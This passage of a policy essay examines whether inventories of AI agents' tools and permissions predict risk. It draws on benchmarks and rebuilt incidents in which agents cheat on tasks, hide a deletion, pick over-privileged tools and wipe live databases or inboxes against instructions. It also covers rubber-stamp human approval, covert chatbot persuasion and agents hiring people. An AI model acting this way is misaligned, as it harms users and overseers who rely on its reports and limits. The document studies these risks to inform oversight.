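*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and treats a new tool or a new environment as grounds for renewing them. Minor changes could go through a faster review. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the change, and a company may not know that a supplier has altered a tool.

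Access is easier to recheck than behavior because some of the checks are fast enough to repeat constantly. Amazon's newer tool returns 99% of its results in under 349 milliseconds, so a company can run it every time somebody edits a policy. The company can also quickly compare today's tool list with the one from the audit and block any tool that has changed until a person has looked at it. This comparison won't catch a server that changes its code but keeps the same description. A company can prevent that for software it runs itself by locking the version, but for a remote server it depends on the supplier.

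Rerunning a large set of behavioral tests after every edit to a tool is impractical. An inventory should therefore state its date, the versions it covers, which entries are rechecked automatically, and which need manual review but have not had it since the last audit.

### Checking with the system that grants access

For most entries, the best evidence comes from the system that can refuse the request. The payment company knows which key the shop gave its agent and what that key allows, because it has to decide whether to honor each request. The refund tool's description is only someone's summary of those permissions. The agent's own account is weaker evidence still, because the model has little information beyond the descriptions it has received.

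The auditor can also test these systems directly. To check the cap on refunds, they can use the agent's key to request a refund of $201 and see whether the payment company refuses it. This also tests behavior, but the software being tested is short and predictable, and it doesn't detect when it is being tested. One refusal doesn't prove that every request above $200 will fail, but together with the company's record of the limit, it is good evidence that the cap works.

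A search of every file for forgotten tokens may never be complete, but the service that issues tokens can list every one it has issued for an account, with the scope of each. PocketOS could have learned from its hosting provider that a token for managing domains existed and what else it permitted, if the provider displayed the full scope. The list doesn't show which tokens an agent can find, but the company can cancel every token that nobody can account for, which makes any copies useless.

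Approval gates are an exception, because the outside service usually can't detect whether a person approved a request. That evidence has to come from the host application's settings, or from the server if it requires a human answer before acting. Environment entries depend on the container's rules, which a solver or scanner may be able to check.

An outside auditor who takes this approach needs the account owner's permission, unless the law provides another way in, because a payment company, for example, will normally discuss a key only with the owner. Many services also describe their scopes vaguely or offer only broad ones. And an agent that runs under a person's own account may look like that person to every service. Giving each agent its own identity and keys solves much of this, because the services' records then show that agent's permissions separately from anyone else's.

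## Whether more access means more risk

Even a complete and verified inventory shows only what an agent can do. People who use one to decide how strictly to control an agent also assume that more access means more risk, the third premise in the case for inventories. This assumption is usually right for a single agent, since gaining a payment tool gives it a way to lose money. The assumption is much less reliable for comparing two agents, because the one with less access may misuse that access far more often.

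### Expected harm

A standard measure of risk is expected harm. To calculate it, you multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Let *R* be the agent's reach, *p*ₐ the probability that the agent does harm through action *a* on a given day, and *s*ₐ the severity of that harm. Then:

*E* = Σ *p*ₐ × *s*ₐ, where the sum runs over every action *a* in *R*

An inventory gives *R* and often a cap on *s*ₐ, such as the refund agent's limit of $5,000 a day, but it gives no probabilities. The inventory alone therefore shows only that the expected loss from refunds is between $0 and $5,000 a day.

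Ranking agents by access alone can put them in the wrong order of risk, because it ignores how likely each one is to cause harm. Suppose agent A can move $1,000,000 and has a 0.00001 chance each day of losing it all, while agent B can spend only $2,000 but has a 0.05 chance each day of wasting it all. A's expected loss is 0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $10 a day, and B's is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100 a day. B's expected loss is ten times A's, even though A has access to 500 times as much money.

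Ranking these two agents by access gives the wrong answer, because A's probability of a loss is 1/5,000 of B's and would have to be more than 1/500 of B's for the ranking to be right. In general, ranking by access works when agents differ more in how much they could lose than in how likely they are to lose it. This condition may not hold in practice, because companies presumably give large budgets to the agents they trust most and watch most closely, so the agents with the most access may also be the least likely to misuse it.

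An evaluator can estimate B's probability fairly easily by testing, since a daily chance of 0.05 should produce a loss within a few weeks. A's probability is much harder to estimate. The evaluator would need about 300,000 simulated days without a loss to be 95% confident that it is below 0.00001 per day, by the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs. Even showing that A's expected loss is smaller than B's would take 30,000 such days.

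Incident reports also don't show whether more access means more risk. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An automated classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 79% as negligible or minor. But nobody knows how many runs went well, so a kind of agent with many reports may just have many users.

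### Different conduct with the same access

Agents with the same access can differ in how likely they are to misuse it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An honest agent in the same scenario would have had the same permission to delete files.

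OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often. Models from the same company can also differ a lot. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The test is too small to separate models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1% with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan doesn't specify in its summary whether every model had the same tools, so some of the difference in scores may come from the software around the models.

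Other tests are clearer on this point but show smaller differences. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ran 13 models on one suite of tool-use tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. It also compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and environments. The one with more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, exploited the shortcuts substantially more often. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five models in AISI's hacking evaluations that range only from 7.8% to 14.1%.

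If cheating rates could stand in for the probability of harm, even an eightyfold difference in them wouldn't outweigh a 500-fold difference in what two agents could lose. Ranking by access would then put agents as far apart as A and B in the right order of risk. But these tests vary only the model, and real agents also differ in their tasks, their supervision and what they have just read.

What an agent has just read can strongly affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that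 had seen an empty record. An inventory would probably list the shared record of teammates' work as a harmless read-only source.

### Choosing more privilege than a task needs

Some tests measure what agents do with access they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which is enough to complete the task. In one scenario, an employee gets a new manager, and the agent can record the change through the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient, so an agent that picks a higher-privilege tool doesn't need it for the task.

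Yang and colleagues tested eleven models with the same six tools, so an inventory would have been identical for every model. The researchers made some calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privilege, and measured how often each model used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

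Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. An auditor who watched the model while every service worked would have seen few of these cases.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) found higher rates with a different design. It tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. In one task, the model had to pick a skill (a set of written instructions) from a library of 20. In the other, it was given a skill and had to choose tools without going beyond what the skill allowed. Nobody told the models to prefer low privilege. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 tool choices.

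These failure rates also count cases in which the model took no action. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate on tool choices, but it took no action in 22.8% of them, and its rate of over-privileged choices (43.8%) was the lowest of the ten models. The tool task also counts a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one with no more power than the rest. That partly explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate below 10% in ToolPrivBench but 56.0% here. For the same reason, we can't use a rate from one benchmark as the corresponding probability for an agent at work.

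Both studies nevertheless give a good reason to remove access that an agent doesn't need. Agents often use a broad administrator tool even when the task doesn't require it, and removing the tool prevents this. But the same results show how a longer inventory can go with lower risk. An agent whose only tool writes directly to the employee database has to use that tool for every change. If its owner adds a narrow tool for changing managers, a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 will probably use the narrow tool for most of those changes.

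An inventory can also change how an agent behaves if the agent sees it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models with a short note after each tool's description. The note gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In the model with the largest drop, the notes cut premature use of higher-privilege tools by 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Notes in the same format about response times didn't have this effect, so the content of the notes mattered, not just the extra text.

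On most models, the notes mainly delayed the use of a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried the others once. They worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any higher-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agents' access never changed, so an auditor comparing inventories would have seen no improvement.

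### Rebuilding reported incidents

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by offering agents unusual temptations. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) started from real incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 reports and built 108 simulations of 96 incidents. Each simulation contains the hazard identified in the report as the cause, and nearly all have a matched control without it. Software checks the final state of the files, accounts or messages for harm, because agents often misreport what they have done.

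Wang and colleagues tested five models, which caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. The incident a session reproduced explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and the model explained 2%. The choice of model seems to matter more in Gray Swan's results because Gray Swan tested 20 models, including a few with very high rates, while Wang and colleagues' five behaved fairly similarly.

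The result partly supports using inventories, because some of the hazards depend on what the agent can access. In one simulation, running a project's tests wipes the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. A list of tools would be the same for both, but an inventory of which database each command can change would show the difference. Other hazards, such as a very long inbox or an amount of cryptocurrency in an unexpected unit, would not appear in any inventory.

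Harm also fell when the agents received better information. Wang and colleagues took the simulations that each model had failed most often, where harm rates were 85% to 98%, and added a warning after every tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models caused harm in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length instead, the rates were 83% to 98%.

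Restricting access also reduced harm. With checks such as spending caps and narrower credentials, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions. When the researchers varied the scenario to get around the checks, for instance by moving data to a path that a blocklist didn't cover, that rose to between 10% and 43%. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, no model caused any harm in 27 sessions, though GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of those 27 tasks. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, so it was more careful than the people in Yan's experiment. These results support the third premise for a single agent, since the same model usually did less harm with less access.

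More access sometimes reduces harm only if the agent is told about it. Some of the simulations included a safe way to finish the task, such as a command that ran the tests on a temporary database. The rate of harm stayed between 67% and 100% when the safe command was available but not mentioned in the task, and dropped to between 17% and 60% when the task mentioned it.

### Access that agents have and access they use

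Logs of real work record how often agents use their access. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible and estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The typical action therefore looks supervised and reversible. An inventory of the same agents could seem more alarming, because it would list sending email as an irreversible action no matter how often the agents did it.

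But 0.8% of a million is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. Logs are good for estimating the probability of frequent, small losses like agent B's, but a loss like agent A's usually won't appear in them until it happens. Logs are probably most useful alongside an inventory, because they show which permissions an agent never uses, and a company can remove those without losing much.

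### What inventories would have shown in four incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The customer had told it many times to make no changes without permission. A good inventory would have listed a command line and credentials for the live database, noted that no approval gate was enforced, and classified the code freeze as an instruction the model might not follow. This would have distinguished the agent from coding agents that can't reach live data, but not from those with the same access that never deleted anything. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the incident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, although the inventory was the same in all of them.

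The inbox deletion that Yan described involved OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emails belonged to an alignment director at Meta. The agent lost the instruction to only suggest deletions when it condensed its earlier conversation to save space, and it then deleted more than 200 emails. Its inventory would have shown that it could delete email without an enforced gate. That warning is useful, but it would apply equally to any other assistant set up to tidy an inbox, and it would have been the same before and after the agent lost the instruction.

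In a third incident, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, copied some files that were only placeholders for data stored in Apple's iCloud, then deleted the originals. The inventory would have listed permission to read, copy and delete files, which almost any agent that organizes files needs. The danger came from the files being placeholders. Wang and colleagues ran this scenario in Claude Code and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and both caused the same loss in all three of their attempts. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cause the loss in the researchers' own setup.

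Another rebuilt incident involved a home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. A short alternative name pointed to it, so an agent that mistook the name for an ordinary folder could have destroyed everything inside. An inventory would have recorded that the agent ran under the user's account and could delete anything in that directory, which is true of most coding agents on personal computers. Codex and Claude Code had the same access in the simulation, but neither caused harm in three attempts each.

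In all four cases, the harmful action was within the agent's listed access, so an auditor could have known that the harm was possible. But only the Replit inventory contains anything that most similar agents would lack. Inventories look slightly more useful across the wider set of incidents. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, Wang and colleagues attribute 21 to unchecked authority, meaning a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. An inventory can show that such a control is missing. But another 23 happened because the agent acted on the wrong target, and it may have needed that access for its proper work.

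### Smartphone permissions as a precedent

Android phones raised a similar problem years earlier. They used to show users the permissions an app would receive, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, before they installed it. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code needed. About a third of the 940 apps they examined requested more than they needed. The main reason seemed to be poor documentation rather than bad intentions, since many developers were trying to request only the necessary permissions. An excessive permission was therefore weak evidence that an app was malicious.

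Particular permissions were more informative. In *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, also from 2011, Felt and other colleagues found that 8 of 11 malicious Android apps (73%) requested permission to send text messages, compared with 4% of ordinary apps. Sending messages to premium numbers was an easy way to steal money. But malicious apps are rare, so even this difference is of limited use for identifying them. If 1 app in 1,000 were malicious, a rule that flagged every app with this permission would have a 73% chance of catching the malicious app, but would also flag about 40 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged apps would be malicious.

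Researchers later did better by combining permissions with other evidence. *DREBIN* (2014), by Arp and colleagues, also looked at the functions an app's code used and the network addresses it contained. It detected 94% of malicious apps while wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless ones. If 1 app in 1,000 were malicious, about 9% of flagged apps would be malicious. That is enough to make manual review worthwhile.

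That approach is harder to apply to AI agents. DREBIN learned from more than 5,000 known malicious apps, and an app's code stays the same until somebody updates it. Most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' incidents were ordinary, non-malicious products that made a serious mistake. Another copy with identical permissions might have done the same task safely, so there may be no group of "bad agents" to detect with a permission score.

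### When the worst case matters more

The best argument for inventories is that the people responsible for safety often want to limit the worst case, whatever its probability. Agent B would lose about $36,500 in an average year, which a company can budget for. Agent A would lose only $3,650 on average, but it has roughly a 0.4% chance each year of losing $1,000,000. A small company that couldn't survive this loss should worry more about A, the agent with more access, even though A's expected harm is lower.

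The worst case also matters more if someone is attacking the agent. Probabilities from ordinary work reflect accidental harm, but an attacker will look for the most damaging action available. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna malicious or altered components, such as a mail server that secretly added a recipient, it caused harm in 19 of 39 sessions. For a company that expects attacks, an agent's error rate in ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to its risk.

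A cap on losses also usually still holds when the model changes, unlike a measured probability of harm. On 63 of the simulated incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models, and a future model could be worse. Retesting can be inexpensive, since Wang and colleagues could run all their simulations on a new model for $0.54 to $47, but those simulations cover only incidents that somebody has already reported.

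The reply is weaker for agents that have the same worst case. Two coding agents with command-line access to the same laptop can both delete everything on it, so a buyer can't use their inventories to choose between them, but can use tests of how they behave. The reply is also weaker when the possible harm has no cap, as when an agent could email anything in the mailbox to anyone.

Caps and tests are most useful together, because a lower cap reduces how much testing a company needs. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of $10 a day. If an agent can lose $1,000,000, the daily probability of that loss must be at most 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 clean simulated days to establish. If the company lowers the cap to $20,000, a probability of 0.0005 is acceptable, and 6,000 clean days are enough.

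## Effects that pass through people, other agents and large numbers

Spending caps and behavioral tests both deal with harm that an agent does itself. The fourth premise in the case for inventories is that regulators should mostly worry about this kind of harm. The simplest counterexample is a chatbot with no tools, which has an empty inventory but can still cause harm because people act on what it tells them.

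### Systems that only talk

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. For some participants, the model was instructed to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The others discussed something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who completed all these steps by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

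Conversation can also move money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An inventory would have listed a key that let the model take up to 21 pence from each person's account, but it would not have listed the model's ability to raise donations by that amount through conversation.

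The researchers paid people to have these conversations, which may rarely happen otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Basic income came up for only 60% of the people with the altered chatbot, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters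 to encourage it.

This is the best evidence here on ordinary use. It suggests that a chatbot's covert influence on any one user is small, but the total could still be large. If the 1-point shift is real, it would change 100,000 votes among ten million users. An access inventory doesn't record the number of users or the hidden instructions. The altered and unaltered chatbots had the same tools, including web search, so their inventories would have been identical.

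### Hiring people to do the work

An agent with some money can hire people instead of persuading them. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of Andon Market gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom the startup Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. Much of this account comes from the startup's co-founder, who has an interest in making the agent sound independent. In a café that the company runs the same way, an agent with no tool for making coffee hired a barista, whom it can tell to make some.

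RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, offers this kind of help to any agent that can connect to it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job posts there and found that 99 came through MCP or another programming interface instead of the website. The median pay was $25 per worker. The number of posts by agents is uncertain, because a person may have been behind any of the 99 and an agent using a browser would have looked like a person. Workers couldn't tell which posters were agents either, since the site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human. In a later sample of 779 tasks, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found that 48.5% called for action in the physical world.

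An agent that hires people can get them to do whatever they will agree to for the price, given what it has told them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal essay, argues that such an agent gains every physical capability a person has, but that goes too far, because a hired person can refuse, do the job badly or call the police. The agent could still get a lot done, because workers, as Mehta and Deshkumar note, see only the description of their own task. Someone who would never agree to help with a burglary might photograph a building's back entrance for $25 without knowing what the picture was for.

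### A correct inventory of the wrong thing

A more thorough audit would not help in these cases, as it could have with the forgotten token in the PocketOS incident. An inventory that omitted that token would have been wrong, but the petition chatbot's empty inventory is correct. It also measures directness accurately, because directness covers only effects with no human in between, and a human signed every petition. The risk came through those people, so a measure of directness does not capture it.

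To deal with persuasion, a regulator needs other information, such as how many people use the system, what instructions it has, and how persuasive it is in tests.

Hired labor falls somewhere between hidden access and persuasion. An inventory can list an agent's marketplace account, phone line and wage budget, and the budget limits how much work the agent can buy. But nobody can list in advance what the workers might do. Hiring people is open-ended in the same way as using a browser or a command line, although workers can refuse tasks.

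This defense of the inventory assumes that the person who signs, pays or approves really stands between the system and the effect.

### When a person breaks the chain

Lawyers have long had to decide when one person's act makes an earlier person's contribution too remote to count as the cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person has caused it. A later human act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed, which generally excludes acts done under threat or because of a mistake.

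Suppose an agent proposes paying $40,000 to a new supplier, and a person has to approve the payment. Consider three versions of that person:

- A manager spends an hour on the contract, phones the supplier and two of its other customers, and approves.
- A clerk approves 400 requests a day, and this one is number 312.
- A user reads the proposal as carefully as the manager, but relies on the agent's false statement that the supplier has passed a background check.

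The manager's decision meets all of Hart and Honoré's conditions, so the payment is the manager's act and the agent only prepared it.

The clerk was free to refuse and knew that the button approved a payment, but it is doubtful that the clerk deliberated. Handling 400 requests in an eight-hour day allows 72 seconds for each, with no time for anything else. Real reviewers may be much faster. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, the clerk would finish all 400 in less than an hour.

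The user did deliberate, but with false information about the supplier. On Hart and Honoré's account, the approval doesn't break the causal chain because the user was mistaken. More attention wouldn't have helped unless the user had checked the claim elsewhere. People are not good at noticing false claims during a conversation. In persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The manager is in a better position mainly because of the phone calls.

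All three people would produce the same inventory entry, "payments require human approval".

The petition signers look more like the manager than the clerk, since they had to take several deliberate steps on another website. But whoever deployed the chatbot may still share responsibility for this indirect effect. Hart and Honoré treat persuading someone to act as a separate kind of relationship, in which the persuader can share responsibility even though the other person acted voluntarily.

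### How often people approve

In practice, reviewers of agents' requests seem to behave more like the clerk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They evidently push back more often when reviewing the whole approach to a task than when reviewing one command among hundreds.

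Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what reviewers miss. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using the result to promote an automated alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People protecting their own data would probably refuse more often. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they don't easily explain the decline.

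People's own accounts are consistent with this. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to fix this. Some of Yan's participants could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything. They mostly chose "ask", and they saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Part of that gap could arise because participants who had forbidden a category never saw requests in it. But the group with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach overall.

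Claude Code used to ask for approval by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action so that a person doesn't have to. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

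The change to auto mode complicates the use of directness as a proxy for risk. Removing the person makes the agent's impact more direct by definition, but if Anthropic's figures hold up in ordinary use, auto mode also lets less harm through.

### Is mediation a matter of degree?

One response is to record the probability *q* that the reviewer stops a harmful request, rather than only whether there is a reviewer. The agent's effective directness for that action is then 1 − *q*. This is 1 if nobody reviews the request, 0.86 for Anthropic's testers on average, and 0.95 for testers who had already seen 50 prompts. Suppose 4 of the clerk's 400 daily requests are harmful. If the clerk stops 5% of the harmful ones, an average of 3.8 go through each day, compared with 4 without review. If the clerk stopped 90%, an average of 0.4 would go through.

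This fits the definition from Chan and colleagues, which describes directness as a matter of degree. It also removes an easy way to cheat. If any approval gate counted as full mediation, a company could make its agent look much less direct by having one overworked employee approve its actions.

However, an inventory that included *q* would lose much of the advantage of being easy to check. *q* can't be read from a configuration, because it depends on the reviewer, the kind of request and the time of day. Measuring it requires testing how a person behaves. A single number also doesn't show why a reviewer fails, which matters because the clerk needs fewer requests and the misled user needs a source of information other than the agent.

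Another objection concerns responsibility. The clerk could have refused, unlike someone who was never asked. That difference matters when people work out who made a decision, even if the same payments go through either way. If a hasty approval counted as one-twentieth of a decision, the clerk and the company could each argue that the agent had made it.

Treating mediation as a matter of degree is better for predicting harm, but a yes-or-no entry is better for recording who could have refused, so the inventory should keep the yes-or-no entry for each gate and add facts that probably affect *q* and that somebody can check from logs. These include how many requests each reviewer handles per day, how long a typical decision takes, and whether the reviewer sees any information that the agent didn't write. A company that wants to estimate *q* directly can occasionally plant a harmful request, as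 the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment.

### Effects through other agents

When an agent sends a message to another agent, there may be no person in between. Suppose the online shop's refund agent emails a supplier that an item has sold out, and an agent at the supplier reads the email, ships 500 more and sends a bill, without anyone approving the order. The effect is direct in the defined sense, but the refund agent's inventory lists only "send email".

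Suppose the supplier replaced the clerk who read these emails with an agent last week. The refund agent's impact became more direct even though its tools, credentials and approval gates stayed the same. Directness therefore depends partly on who or what receives an agent's output, and an inventory of one agent can't record that.

Shared documents and public posts extend the problem to readers whom the writer doesn't know. An agent that can edit a list of approved suppliers may cause payments if another agent pays whoever is on the list. An agent that publishes software may change thousands of computers if other people's coding agents install it. Combining the inventories of agents that can communicate works within one company because the company can look up what each agent may do. For public posts, the auditor would need the inventories of every agent that might read them. To be safe, the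 auditor would have to assume that a post could lead to anything those readers can do, which is too broad a bound to be useful.

Habits can spread this way too, as cheating did between teammates in Vaid's experiments. The agents needed only a record of what another agent had done, and no new permission.

### Many agents acting alike

An action can also be harmful only because many agents take it at once. Stein mentions agents flooding an emergency phone line and "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw money together. Stein acknowledges that these risks are still mostly theoretical.

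Suppose 100,000 customers of a bank each have an agent that may withdraw up to $5,000 a day, and the bank can pay out $60 million a day. Each agent has a 2% chance of withdrawing the full amount on a given day, so the bank expects 2,000 withdrawals, or $10 million. How far the number strays from 2,000 depends on whether the agents act alike. With *N* agents, a probability *p* of withdrawing and a correlation *ρ* between any two agents' decisions, the variance of the number of withdrawals is:

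*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If the agents decide independently, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 44 withdrawals. If *ρ* is 0.1, it is about 4,400 withdrawals, or $22 million. The bank runs out of money at 12,000 withdrawals, which would practically never happen with independent agents but is a real possibility with a correlation of 0.1.

Each agent has the same inventory and the same 2% chance of withdrawing in both cases, so auditing or behaviorally testing each agent separately would not reveal a difference. Adding up the inventories wouldn't either, because the limits total $500 million whether or not the agents act alike. That is far more than the bank can pay out, but the same would be true if the 100,000 customers withdrew their own money, so the total can't be used to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one.

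There is reason to expect higher correlation among agents than among people. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few language models, so a flaw in one model, or a bad update to it, affects every agent built on it. Agents also act faster, which leaves the bank less time to react. The degree of correlation in practice is unknown and presumably depends on how much the owners' instructions differ.

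### What a population-level count could show

Measuring some of these effects requires counting agents across a whole market. Stein's survey of public tools, which was part of a trial monitoring project with UK financial authorities, comes closest to such a count. Stein counted 36 times as many public tools in February 2026 as in January 2025, while monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States.

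A count like this can serve as an early warning. If the number of tools that can make payments grows thirtyfold in a year, as it did in Stein's data, a financial regulator has reason to ask banks how many of their customers use agents. A better count would cover agents in use instead of published tools, and record each agent's spending limit and underlying model. The regulator could then see, for example, that agents built on one model control 30% of the deposits at a bank.

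Even that would show only the potential for correlated action. Agents with the same model may behave differently because their owners gave them different instructions, while different models may react identically to the same news. Estimating *ρ* requires observing agents' actions or testing many agents together, for instance by giving a thousand of them the same rumor about a bank and counting how many withdraw money. Stein suggests tracking agents' conduct through their share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or hours, and correlations between their actions. A count of tools would also miss chatbots that only talk, however many people use them.

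The bank is better placed than the agents' owners to prevent a run, because it sees all the withdrawals together. It could limit the total that agents may withdraw in an hour, or slow withdrawals when they rise unusually fast. To apply such a limit only to agents, it would have to tell them apart from human customers, which is hard when both use the same website. Some scholars have proposed giving agents IDs for situations like this.

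## What legal weight an inventory can carry

A bank that limits withdrawals by agents, or a regulator that counts agents, needs rules about what the agents' owners must disclose. Several official texts already mention the tools and permissions of AI systems, but most either treat access as one factor in a wider judgment or advise companies to limit it.

### Where official texts mention access

The EU AI Act is binding law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Alongside the presumption for models above the training-compute threshold, *Article 51* lets the Commission designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. That annex lists "the tools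 it has access to" in the same clause as benchmarks, autonomy and scalability. The Act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Tool access can therefore contribute to a designation but has no fixed weight, so a developer can't tell from a tool list whether the Commission will designate its model.

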